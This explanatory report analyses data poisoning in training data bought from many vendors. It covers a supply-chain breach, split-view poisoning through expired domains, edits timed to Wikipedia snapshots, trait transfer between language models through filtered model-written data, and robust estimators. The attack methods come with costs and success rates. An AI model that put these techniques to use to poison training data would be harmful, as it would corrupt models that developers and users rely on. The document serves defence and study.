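An intruder who steals data may also be able to alter it, depending on what the stolen credentials allow. Someone with permission to change a finished dataset would have the powers of a strong-contamination adversary. This might be difficult at Mercor because, according to the company, many of its customers have the work done on their own platforms, so an intruder on Mercor's servers would find fewer finished items to edit. But an intruder who had the contractors' passwords for those platforms could submit work in their names.

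Mercor told The Record that it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack (*Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The OECD labels the summary containing these figures as AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the exact count. Either estimate is large enough that several of a buyer's 20 vendors could have installed the same malicious release.

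### Tampering with the public web

Some vendors collect documents or images from the web, and others ask their workers to annotate material found there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could reliably get chosen material into datasets built from the web. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could modify the training data and studied the effects.

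They assume an attacker who is fairly unskilled, has little money, and has no inside knowledge of the people who build the dataset. They also assume that everyone who maintains, curates or downloads the dataset is honest. In both of their attacks, a vendor could deliver poisoned items even if everyone in its supply chain had acted honestly.

#### Expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because the images themselves would take up too much space or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user later downloads the images from those addresses. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address, under the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the list and the people who use it see different content.

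"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" checked every domain in ten datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, from two locations, in May and August 2022. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Buying control of 0.01% of the images, about 40,000, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets had a larger share of images on expired domains, with 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains that hosted 0.1% of its images, because the dataset had taken nearly a year to build and some of the earliest domains had expired.

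This kind of attack only reaches people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many there were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning a "not found" message every time. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test the effect, the researchers then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in a local copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose captions suited their purpose. They trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, more than 90% of the attacks made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe. The 1,000 images were far fewer than $60 could buy, but the tests don't show how many poisoned items an attacker would need for a language model.

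A vendor that drew 10,000 items at random from that copy would probably deliver none of the 1,000 poisoned images, since the average is 0.025 per delivery. Vendors rarely sample at random, though. If the attacker chose images of a certain kind of dog, and a vendor sold dog photographs from the same list, the poisoned share of its delivery could be far higher than in the original dataset.

Dataset maintainers can defend against this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets adopted hashes. Checking the hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection called CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals because websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed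 the rest. A vendor paid by the item would have a reason to skip the check, since each rejected image would reduce its pay.

#### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

The second attack needs only a few minutes of control. People who train models on Wikipedia download snapshots, which Wikipedia produces twice a month, rather than copying the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but if a malicious edit is on the page when the snapshot process reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

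English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several parallel processes each copied a block of articles in order. Wikipedia also published live statistics on their progress. From these statistics and the record of which edits had made it into the previous snapshot, Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that editors took more than an hour to undo about 32% of the bad edits they reverted.

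"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" concluded that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Among the other languages studied, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they don't expect an attacker to reach such numbers, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit survives until the snapshot. An attacker who cares about ten articles can make ten edits and repeat any that fail.

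Every snapshot must contain some ordinary vandalism, even if the vandals didn't time their edits, because editors take time to revert it. This is the only type of corruption in the web material that certainly occurs, although it is hardly ever an attempt to influence a model.

#### Shared collections

A poisoned web page matters more if many datasets include it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that users rarely downloaded the largest image lists in full and instead built smaller datasets from them. LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, for example, consist almost entirely of images from a single list, LAION-2B-en. Two vendors who each used one of these smaller datasets would be selling images from the same list.

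Wikipedia is just as widely shared. It supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early Google language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection. The multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. More specialised products also draw on it, such as WikiQA, a question-answering dataset with more than 30,000 downloads. A vendor that sells question-answering examples may therefore pass on text from a particular Wikipedia snapshot without ever having copied a page itself.

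Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of a very large crawl of the web, is another shared starting point, and it is harder to protect. Its snapshots save people who train large models from crawling the web themselves, so many of them use the same copies. Hashes don't help much because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no trusted earlier version to compare with. There is also no curator who can recognise a malicious edit, and a legitimate web page may change completely between two visits. They suggest trusting a statement only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one.

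### Traits that travel through model-written data

Contractors at several vendors may use the same chatbot to draft answers. Its tendencies could then reach the buyer through each vendor, even when every answer looks fine. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and co-workers on what they called subliminal learning shows how little of a trait needs to be visible in the data for a model to learn it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. In the original number experiments, this filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the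 remaining data and never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

The effect can be large. Nief and colleagues gave each student 10,000 number sequences, the size of one delivery in the running example. In one test, a small model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about preferences before training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward.

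The effect is also fragile. When Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, the share of wolf answers fell back to about 13%. The effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and it vanished when they trained all of the weights. Preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, and none of the preferences they tried transferred in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. They concluded that the phenomenon is a by-product of LoRA and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

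That conclusion may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and co-workers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through a paid OpenAI service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a different explanation of the transfer, in which the student picks up a steering vector from the teacher's output. A steering vector is a fixed direction in a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour one way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that when the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the rest of the chain.

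In the original subliminal learning result, hidden traits pass from teacher to student only when both are the same model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a LessWrong post, calls this the key limitation of the result, and it is the one that matters most to a buyer of data. In the Scale AI case, contractors used a GPT model to write material for Google's systems. If the original result holds, hidden traits should not have passed from the GPT model to Google's, although openly wrong answers still could have. The danger would be greater for a developer whose own chatbot the contractors were using, because its next model may start from the same weights.

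Subliminal transfer does not fit the theorists' division of sources into honest and corrupt. No single item is bad, so there is no α to count. Every item comes from a slightly shifted distribution, like data from an honest source with a small drift, η. In the theory, a small drift causes a small error in whatever the buyer is estimating, and an estimate of which numbers are common would be only slightly off. But the student's preference for wolves, which is not part of that estimate, changed by about 40 percentage points.

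These results all came from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately gave the teacher models a trait. A chatbot that contractors secretly use might have no unusual trait to pass on, but if it did, a vendor's reviewers would be unlikely to spot it in the text.

### Why poisoning may be missing from the record

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a talk on the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks". He suggested that researchers had focused on the potential harm and neglected whether an attack was possible in practice.

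Attackers may also have had easier ways to make money. The contractors at Scale could collect payment for gibberish, and the people behind the LiteLLM attack could sell or ransom what they stole. Poisoning a model brings no immediate income, and the attacker may have to wait months to find out whether it worked, if the buyer ever releases the model.

But the cases that become public are a skewed sample. Gibberish draws attention because it is useless, and an extortionist has to announce a theft to profit from it. The reporting on Scale depended on documents that journalists happened to obtain. A competent poisoner would submit items that look like good work, and a vendor that found some might fix the problem without telling its customers. A wholly malicious vendor could also go unreported, because buyers who noticed its bad data would stop ordering from it, perhaps without ever deciding whether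 it was dishonest or incompetent.

Carlini and colleagues looked for unreported attacks by searching for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, where they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match, a domain bought by a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. Two other domains seemed to have changed hands, but their registrations had only lapsed for a while. The search would have missed an attacker with a few images on each of many small domains.

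They found no attack in LAION-400M either. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed, on 4.2 million domains, but they examined only a few thousand of those domains, roughly one in a thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. They also had only numerical summaries of the original images, so they would have counted a poisoned picture as unchanged if it closely resembled the one it replaced.

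## What happens when many vendors each deliver a few poisoned items?

If each item has a 0.01% chance of being bad, independently of the others, about 20 of the buyer's 200,000 items will be bad. But a vendor is wholly honest only if all 10,000 of its items are. If δ (delta) is the chance that any one item is bad, a delivery of n items has a 1 − (1 − δ)^n chance of containing at least one bad item. Here that chance is 63%, so on average 12 or 13 of the 20 vendors will deliver at least one bad item.

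A guarantee that needs a majority of clean vendors is then of little use, because there is a 93% chance that ten or more of the 20 have a bad item. The average number of vendors with a bad item reaches ten when δ is about 0.007% if each delivers 10,000 items, and about 0.0007% if each delivers 100,000. Large deliveries make whole-source methods accurate, but they also make each vendor more likely to have a bad item.

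An adversary who can choose where the bad items go needs even fewer. Ten are enough, one in each of ten deliveries, whereas taking over ten whole vendors would mean supplying 100,000 bad items.

Ng and colleagues assume that every item from an uncontaminated source is an independent draw from the same distribution. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* formally states a batch problem in which every uncorrupted batch stays exactly as it was drawn. Taken literally, a vendor with one replaced item counts as corrupted under either definition.

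### Bad cells and spoiled rows

Statisticians have the same problem with tables, such as medical records with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Classical robust statistics treats each row as either sound or bad, but a typing error affects only one cell. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) was the first publication to model cells going bad independently. In this model, if 5% of cells are bad, fewer than half of the rows are clean once the table has 14 columns. If 1% are bad, it takes 69 columns.

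The formula for the share of rows with at least one bad cell predates the model. In their review *Cellwise Outliers*, Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) recall that Alfio Marazzi and Werner Stahel presented it as an open problem in seminars at ETH Zürich in the early 1980s. In the review's example, with 70 columns and 5% of cells bad, 97% of rows contain at least one bad cell.

A vendor that delivers 10,000 items is like a table row with 10,000 cells, except that a table's columns measure different things while a vendor's items all come from one distribution. The limit on row-based methods also applies to vendors. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2021) shows that an adversary who can alter a share α of all the cells in a table with n columns is no stronger than one who can take over a share αn of the rows. Any guarantee for bad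 rows therefore also covers bad cells, as long as αn is below one half. Above that, the adversary can reach more than half of the rows and the error has no limit. With 10,000 items per vendor, αn reaches one half when α is 0.005%, which is ten items in the buyer's pool.

Liu and colleagues also found that redundancy reduces the damage. If a table contains exact copies of a column, a statistician can use them to repair a bad cell. For normally distributed data, the error falls in proportion to the number of columns an adversary must corrupt before part of the underlying pattern is lost. A buyer could get a similar benefit by having three people label each message, since one bad label would differ from two good ones.

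Calculations can also spread the damage from one cell to others. Alqallaf and colleagues generated 20 rows with two columns and made 30% of the values in each column bad. Each column's median was still a fair summary because most of its values were good. They then replaced the two columns with weighted sums of both. A sum is clean only if both of its parts are, so only 49% of the values in each new column were clean, and the medians no longer reflected the clean data. A vendor's average is also a weighted sum, in this case of 10,000 items. One extreme item can ruin it, and a method that compares vendors by their averages will then treat the whole vendor as bad even though its other 9,999 items are good.

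Statisticians responded by treating each cell, rather than each row, as the unit that can be corrupted. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) point out in *Challenges of cellwise outliers* that the median of each column is enough to find the centre of the data, because most cells in each column are still good. Estimating how columns relate to one another is harder. One recent method, cellMCD, alternates between flagging suspicious cells and re-estimating these relationships from the rest. It penalises each flag to avoid discarding too much data, and by default it keeps at least 75% of each column.

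A bad cell in a data table can look normal on its own. In a table of 297 cars that Hubert and colleagues discuss, an acceleration time of 0 seconds is obviously wrong, but the width listed for a Fiat 500 Abarth is normal among the widths of all the cars and looks too small only when compared with that car's other features. A reviewer who checks a vendor's items one at a time could miss a poisoned answer for the same reason.

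### When a few bad items do little harm

Treating every vendor that has a bad item as wholly corrupted is too pessimistic if each item can have only a small effect. Suppose a buyer gets 10,000 messages from each of 20 vendors and wants to know what share are complaints. Ten bad messages change a vendor's figure by at most 0.1 percentage points. The buyer can combine the 20 figures with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest few and the lowest few and averages the rest. If an adversary raises every figure by up to 0.1 points, the value at each position in the sorted list rises by at most 0.1 points, and so does the trimmed mean. The bad items therefore add at most α (here 0.1 points) to the error, even if all 20 vendors have some.

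Qiao and Valiant's original batch model allows honest sources to drift by up to η, with an error of order η + ε/√n. Counting stray poisoned items as drift makes η equal to α. With one corrupt vendor in 20, the error is about 0.0006 if every other vendor has one bad item and 0.0015 if every other vendor has ten. Both are smaller than the 0.0022 of sampling error in 200,000 honest items. Their proof doesn't strictly cover an adversary who picks items from a finished batch, but the trimmed-mean argument does for a single proportion.

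Their algorithm tolerates drift by searching for a range instead of a single value. To estimate the share of complaints, it counts the complaints in each delivery. An honest vendor's count behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is within η of the true share. The algorithm looks for a window of width 4η such that some mixture of coins with biases inside the window reproduces the observed counts, apart from a discrepancy of 2ε for the corrupt vendors. It returns the middle of the window. The constants in the proof are large. The final bound is 6η + 120ε/√n, and because ε must be below 1/900, the theorem allows a corrupt vendor only if the buyer has more than 900 vendors.

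#### Why the drift term stays

No algorithm can remove the error caused by η, even with more data. Suppose the true share of complaints is 60%, but every vendor's annotators use a slightly loose definition and label 61% of messages as complaints. If the true share were 62% and every vendor used a slightly strict definition, the result could also be 61%. The deliveries would look the same in both cases, so any estimate would be wrong by at least one point in one of them, however many vendors the buyer hires and even if none of them is corrupt.

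Qiao and Valiant's lower bound shows that, on top of this ambiguity, corrupt vendors can hide a further gap of ε/√(2n) between the two cases. With η = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the true shares can differ by 0.02035 and still produce identical data. The unavoidable error is half that difference, about 0.0102, and drift accounts for 98% of it.

This worst case requires the vendors to drift in the same direction. If 20 vendors each drifted by one point in random directions, their average would be off by only about 0.2 points. Honest differences between vendors may partly cancel, but an adversary who plants items in every delivery can shift every vendor's data in the same direction.

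### Why it matters who picks the items

Counting bad items as drift works when each item is one of a few types, because replacing a share α of a batch changes its mix of types by only about α. But when each item's value has no upper limit, an adversary can use one item to move a vendor's average as far as they like.

Rejecting absurd values does not solve the problem, because an adversary can also remove good items. Suppose one honest item in 10,000 has a value of 100 standard deviations and the rest are close to zero. The variance is about 1 and the true mean is 0.01. A pool of 20 deliveries contains about 20 of these extreme items. An adversary who can replace one item per delivery reads them all, finds at least one extreme item in about 63% of deliveries, and swaps one for an ordinary item in each of those. The average falls from about 0.01 to about 0.004, and none of the remaining items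 looks suspicious.

Someone who replaced 20 items at random would remove an extreme one about once in 500 attempts, which is why Aliakbarpour and colleagues regard chosen replacements as far more damaging than random ones. However, a distribution that never produced extreme items would also be only 0.0001 away from the honest one, so a vendor with a systematic gap in its data could do similar harm by accident. But the adversary can match its changes to what each delivery contains, which the proofs for drifting sources don't allow for.

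The problem gets worse when each item is a long list of numbers. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries, each with a variance of 1. An honest item then lies about 100 units from the centre, because small differences add up over the entries. A planted item can lie at the same distance with its whole difference in one direction, so it can't be detected by distance alone. An honest item typically differs from the centre by only about 1 in that direction. If each vendor delivers 10,000 items and ten of them are planted this way, each vendor's average shifts by 10 × 100/10,000 = 0.1 in that direction, where the normal variation between vendors is only 0.01.

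These items raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 11, since a share of 0.001 at a distance of 100 contributes 0.001 × 100² = 10. A buyer who checks the variance in every direction will notice. A careful adversary would plant items closer to the centre, so that they add no more than about 1 to the variance. If the items make up a share α of the data, their distance can then be at most 1/√α, and they shift the mean by at most α × 1/√α = √α. With ten bad items per delivery, α is 0.001, so the items can be about 32 units out and shift the mean by about 0.032.

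The same reasoning gives the √(ε/n) rate for wholly corrupt vendors, who are easier to detect because honest vendors' averages have a variance of only 1/n.

### A model with both kinds of corruption

Real tables can contain both bad rows and bad cells, and Hubert and colleagues describe a recent model by Centofanti and co-workers that allows both, along with missing values. Aliakbarpour and colleagues use a similar two-level model for batches, in which a share ε of the vendors is wholly adversarial and each remaining vendor's delivery has a share α of its items replaced. Each item is a list of d numbers, and they assume only that honest items have variance at most 1 in every direction.

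The best achievable error in estimating the mean is provably of order √(ε/n) + √α + √(d/(nN)), where the last term is the sampling error that would exist without any corruption. The rate is the same in a milder variant that has no planted items but lets each honest vendor's own mean lie up to √α from the target.

Simpler approaches don't achieve this rate in general:

- Averaging each vendor's items and then comparing the vendors works when α is zero. With planted items, one per vendor is enough to make every average useless.
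- Pooling all the items and treating a share ε + α as bad gives an error of order √(ε + α). The buyer loses the advantage of knowing which items arrived together.
- Cleaning up each vendor's data separately requires each vendor to deliver at least about d/α items. If d is 10,000 and α is 0.001, that is ten million items per vendor.

#### How the algorithm works

The algorithm builds on an older idea in robust statistics. If a large subset of the data has a small variance in every direction, its average must be close to the true mean, because a few bad items can't move the average far without raising the variance. Finding such a subset is therefore enough to estimate the mean, even if the subset contains some bad items.

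Aliakbarpour and colleagues apply the idea to items and vendors together. The algorithm looks for a selection of vendors, and of items within them, that meets two sets of conditions:

1. Each selected vendor keeps a share 1 − α of its items. Across the whole pool, the variance of the kept items is at most 2 in every direction. This removes gross outliers, whether they came from corrupt vendors or were planted in honest ones.
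2. The selection includes a share 1 − ε of the vendors. The averages of their kept items have a variance of at most 1/n + α/ε in every direction. This removes vendors that are far from the rest even after the first clean-up.

The second limit is looser, which lets the proof work with fewer items. With one bad item per delivery and ε = 0.05, α/ε is 0.002, which is 20 times the normal variance between vendors' averages. A corrupt vendor could pass the test with an average about 0.2 from the others. But it has only 5% of the weight, so it would move the final answer by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is √α. The planted items could already cause an error of that size.

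The proof must also account for bad items that remain in honest vendors' data. Within an honest vendor, the adversary has changed at most a share α of the items and the selection drops at most another α, so the kept items differ from the original batch in at most a share 2α. Because the variance is limited, this difference moves the average by at most about √α. Methods with a single level of filtering don't have this error term, because every item from a correctly trusted source is genuine.

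Trying every selection is infeasible because there are about 10^33 ways to choose which ten items to drop from a single delivery. The algorithm instead solves a sum-of-squares relaxation, an easier problem that doesn't require a definite yes or no for each item, and it runs in polynomial time. The solution may not describe any actual selection, but the proof guarantees that its mean is close to the true one.

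### The cost of one stray item

If α is above zero, it is at least 1/n, because a vendor can't have a fraction of a bad item. √α is then at least 1/√n, which is larger than √(ε/n). Aliakbarpour and colleagues point out that the term for corrupt vendors therefore disappears from the final rate. Once every vendor may have a single bad item, the bound is the same whether or not some vendors are wholly corrupt, as long as there are few enough of them for the theorem to apply.

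The table shows the rates for the running example, where one vendor out of 20 is wholly corrupt. The rates omit constants and logarithms, so they are only orders of magnitude. Errors for a mean are in standard deviations of a single item. The last column uses α + ε/√n, the rate for a proportion.

| Bad items in each of the other 19 deliveries | Bad items in the pool | Error in a mean, using vendor names | Error in a mean, all items pooled | Error in a proportion, using vendor names |
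|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 10,019 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 10,190 | 0.032 | 0.23 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 11,900 | no guarantee | 0.24 | 0.0105 |

The first 10,000 bad items cause an error of 0.0022 because they all come from one vendor. Adding one bad item from each of the 19 remaining vendors multiplies the error bound by about 4.5, and adding ten from each multiplies it by about 14. Even then, the bound is about a seventh of what the buyer would get by pooling everything and treating 5.1% of the items as bad, so keeping the vendor names is still worthwhile when no vendor is clean.

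How much the stray items matter depends on how extreme honest items can be. The square root in √α comes from assuming only that the variance is bounded. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a buyer estimating one quantity can do much better by taking the median of each delivery. Replacing ten of 10,000 values moves the median by at most about 0.0025 standard deviations, and replacing one moves it by at most about 0.00025. If the buyer then takes a trimmed mean of the 20 medians, the stray items add no more than that to the error. Ng and colleagues cover thin-tailed data, but only when honest batches are completely clean. Aliakbarpour and colleagues allow planted items but assume only bounded variance. Neither covers both kinds of corruption with thin-tailed data in many dimensions.

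### What the theorem requires

The share of vendors that are corrupt, ε, and the share of bad items at each of the others, α, have to satisfy ε + 5α < 1/18, or about 5.6%. If a buyer has 20 vendors, two corrupt ones make ε 10%, which breaks the condition. If one is corrupt, each of the others can have at most 11 bad items per 10,000. If none are corrupt, the limit is 111 per 10,000.

α also has to cover the worst of the honest vendors, so an average isn't enough. If each item is bad with a probability of 0.01%, the average is one bad item per delivery, but there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 20 vendors has three or more. The buyer would need to set α at 0.0003 or higher, which gives an error of about 0.017 instead of 0.01. A vendor with 800 junk items from one bad project is far beyond any α that the theorem allows. The buyer can count that vendor as wholly corrupt, but this uses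 up the only place that the condition leaves for one.

The buyer doesn't have to know the shares in advance, but it does need some trusted data. Aliakbarpour and colleagues describe a search that starts with the largest shares the theorem allows and repeatedly halves them. It tests each resulting estimate against samples known to be clean and stops near the smallest guess that still works. The search adds only a logarithmic number of runs. For a buyer of training data, the clean samples might be items that its own staff wrote or checked.

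The theorem requires far more than 20 vendors. Its full statement assumes that n is much smaller than d, so no vendor has enough data to estimate the mean alone. It also requires the total number of items, nN, to be at least about d/α. Since d is larger than n, there must be more than 1/α vendors, which is more than 10,000 if each has one bad item or more than 1,000 if each has ten. With only 20 vendors and d larger than n, sampling error alone would be above 0.22, as large as the error from pooling everything. The table therefore shows how the rates compare, not what this buyer would achieve in high dimensions. To estimate one or a few quantities, the buyer doesn't need the theorem and can take a trimmed mean of robust averages computed for each vendor.

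The algorithm may also be impractical, even though it runs in polynomial time. It has a variable for every item, and for 200,000 items, even a relaxation that tracked only pairs would need about 20 billion entries. Aliakbarpour and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it works at the scale of a real data purchase.

The result also concerns the mean of a fixed distribution, so it doesn't extend directly to a trained model. The theorem assumes one fixed target and fresh draws. Each training step does average the adjustments computed from a group of items, but those adjustments change as the model changes, and training reuses the same items many times. An adversary also doesn't have to move an average by much to change how a model behaves. Ten items that teach a model how to respond to one rare phrase could leave the mean of almost everything else in the data unchanged.

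## Is poison spread across vendors less harmful than one wholly poisoned vendor?

Suppose an adversary controls 10,000 of the buyer's 200,000 items and can either fill one vendor's delivery with them or put 500 in each of the 20 deliveries. If it wants to make the model worse on average, whether concentrating or spreading the items works better depends on how much the vendors differ. If it wants to plant a single behaviour, 10,000 items may be far more than it needs, and the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the data.

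### Variation between vendors and within them

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, worked out what each arrangement costs a model in training. At each training step, every source uses its own data to compute a gradient, the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its errors on those data. A server then combines the gradients and updates the model. A share ε of the sources is wholly corrupt, and every other source has a share α of bad items. (They write f/n for ε and b/m for α.)

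The best achievable error is of order

ε·ζ²/μ + α·σ²/μ.

The error is the trained model's loss on the honest data, a numerical score of how wrong it is, minus the lowest possible loss on that data. ζ² measures how much honest sources' gradients differ from their common average, and σ² how much the gradients of single items differ within one source. μ describes the curvature of the loss. When μ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so distorted gradients can't push the model far.

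The error is about 0.05ζ²/μ if all 10,000 bad items come from one vendor, and about 0.05σ²/μ if every vendor has 500 of them. Concentrated poison therefore does more damage only when ζ², the variance between vendors, is larger than σ², the variance within them. Since the two add up to the total variance of the items' gradients, this happens only when more than half of that variance lies between vendors.

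Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly corrupt sources are the stronger threat because, in practice, sources often hold very different data. Large differences between sources aren't enough to support that conclusion on their own, since items within a source may differ even more.

### Two scenarios the buyer can't tell apart

Like the earlier lower bounds, the proof that no method can do better uses pairs of scenarios that produce identical data. Suppose the buyer is estimating one number, the typical length of a good answer, and the loss is half the squared difference between that estimate and each item's length. Then μ is 1, and gradients differ by as much as the lengths do.

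Nineteen vendors deliver only 200-word answers, and a twentieth delivers only 636-word answers. In the first scenario, the twentieth vendor is corrupt, so the honest vendors' average is 200 words. In the second, it is an honest specialist in long answers, and one of the other 19 is corrupt and has replaced its real data with 200-word answers, so the honest vendors' average is 223 words. The buyer receives the same data in both scenarios, so any estimate of the honest average is off by at least 11 words in one of them. In the second scenario, the honest vendors' individual averages have a standard deviation of just under 100 words, so ζ is about 100.

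The argument for scattered items is almost the same. Suppose every vendor delivers 9,500 answers of 200 words and 500 answers of 636 words. The adversary planted either the 500 long answers or 500 of the short ones. The mean length of the genuine answers is again either 200 or 223 words, and σ is about 100 words. Having 20 vendors doesn't help, because 20 identical deliveries contain no more information than one.

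The two arrangements do equal damage here because ζ and σ are equal. The table gives the error in the fitted length when they differ. This error is about √0.05 times ζ or σ, with constants dropped.

| Type of vendor | ζ (words) | σ (words) | One wholly poisoned vendor | 500 bad items in each delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each with its own kind of answer | 100 | 20 | 22 words | 4.5 words |
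| Mixed | 100 | 100 | 22 words | 22 words |
| Generalists, all sampling the same mix | 1 | 100 | 0.22 words | 22 words |

Poison is worse for the specialists when it is concentrated in one vendor, because a corrupt vendor can make up almost any figure and still look like another specialist. Planted items in an honest vendor's delivery stand out from that vendor's otherwise uniform work.

For generalists, spread-out poison does about a hundred times as much damage as one wholly poisoned vendor. The vendors' averages differ only by chance, so ζ is σ/√n, or 1 word, and the two errors match the earlier bounded-variance rates of 0.0022 and 0.22 standard deviations. Most whole-source theory assumes generalists, which is why one bad vendor looks harmless in it. A buyer who hires one vendor for law, another for medicine and a third for code is closer to the first row.

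Farhadkhani and colleagues match the lower limit with an algorithm that trims twice. Within each source, it drops the most extreme item gradients in every coordinate and averages the rest, then it does the same to the sources' averages. The guarantee has large constants. With one corrupt vendor in 20, it bounds the error at about 1.06ζ²/μ, which is 20 times the simple formula's value, while the proven minimum is about 0.01ζ²/μ. With 500 bad items in each delivery, the bound is about 0.35σ²/μ. The formula therefore can't show which kind of corruption is less harmful when ζ² and σ² differ by only a few times.

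Many robust aggregators are designed for "Byzantine" participants, which can send the server any gradient they like, whereas a data vendor can only influence the gradient through its items. In the same work, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that aggregators built for the Byzantine case also achieve the best possible rate when the adversary can only poison data, so a buyer who uses the stronger defence doesn't get a worse rate. Their proofs require a loss function that satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition (roughly, training can't get stuck at a bad solution). They conjecture that the results hold more widely.

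### An attacker with partial control of some vendors

An older result suggests that it doesn't matter how the poison is spread across vendors. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) introduced (k, p)-poisoning, in which an attacker controls k of the N parties that supply data. Each controlled party's data must stay within total variation distance p of its honest data, so p is roughly the share of its items that the attacker chooses. Setting p = 1 gives whole-source corruption, and setting k = N with p < 1 gives a partial compromise of every vendor.

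They proved that an attacker can always do damage of order at least p·k/N, provided that training already had some constant chance of going wrong. The damage can be a higher chance that the model's error exceeds a chosen level, or a higher average error on one test example of the attacker's choice. With 20 vendors in total, p·k/N is 0.05 whether the attacker controls all of one vendor's items, 10% of the items at ten vendors or 5% at all 20. But the theorem only sets a minimum on the damage, so one arrangement could still be much more harmful than another.

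That minimum can be small. In the underlying result, the attacker raises the average of a bad outcome by about half the product of p·k/N and the outcome's variance. If training would fail 20% of the time without an attack, the variance is 0.16, and an attacker with p·k/N = 0.05 is guaranteed only to raise the failure rate to about 20.4%.

The attack is also worrying because a reviewer who checked the items one by one would find nothing wrong. The parties submit items one after another. When the attacker controls the next item, it draws one from the honest distribution, simulates the rest of the data collection and the training, and keeps the item with a probability equal to how bad the result was. Otherwise it draws again. The harm comes entirely from which items the attacker keeps. Every item it submits is one that an honest party might have submitted, and if the original data had no wrong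 labels, neither do the poisoned data.

Mahloujifar and colleagues call the attack efficient because it runs in polynomial time, but for a large language model, each simulated outcome would require another complete training run.

### When the plain mean beats robust aggregators

Robust aggregators can do harm when vendors are specialists, even if nobody has poisoned anything. Suppose only one of the 20 vendors supplies Welsh. At each training step, almost all of the gradient for the part of the model that handles Welsh comes from that vendor. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of the 20 values drops that vendor's contribution, so the model never learns Welsh. The plain mean keeps a twentieth of that contribution at every step.

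Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that this drawback can outweigh the benefit of robustness when a corrupt source can do only limited damage. In label poisoning, some sources attach wrong labels to genuine inputs, as when hackers mark spam emails as legitimate to confuse a filter. Peng and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier called softmax regression, wrong labels can move a source's gradient only a limited distance from the honest average, even if every label is wrong.

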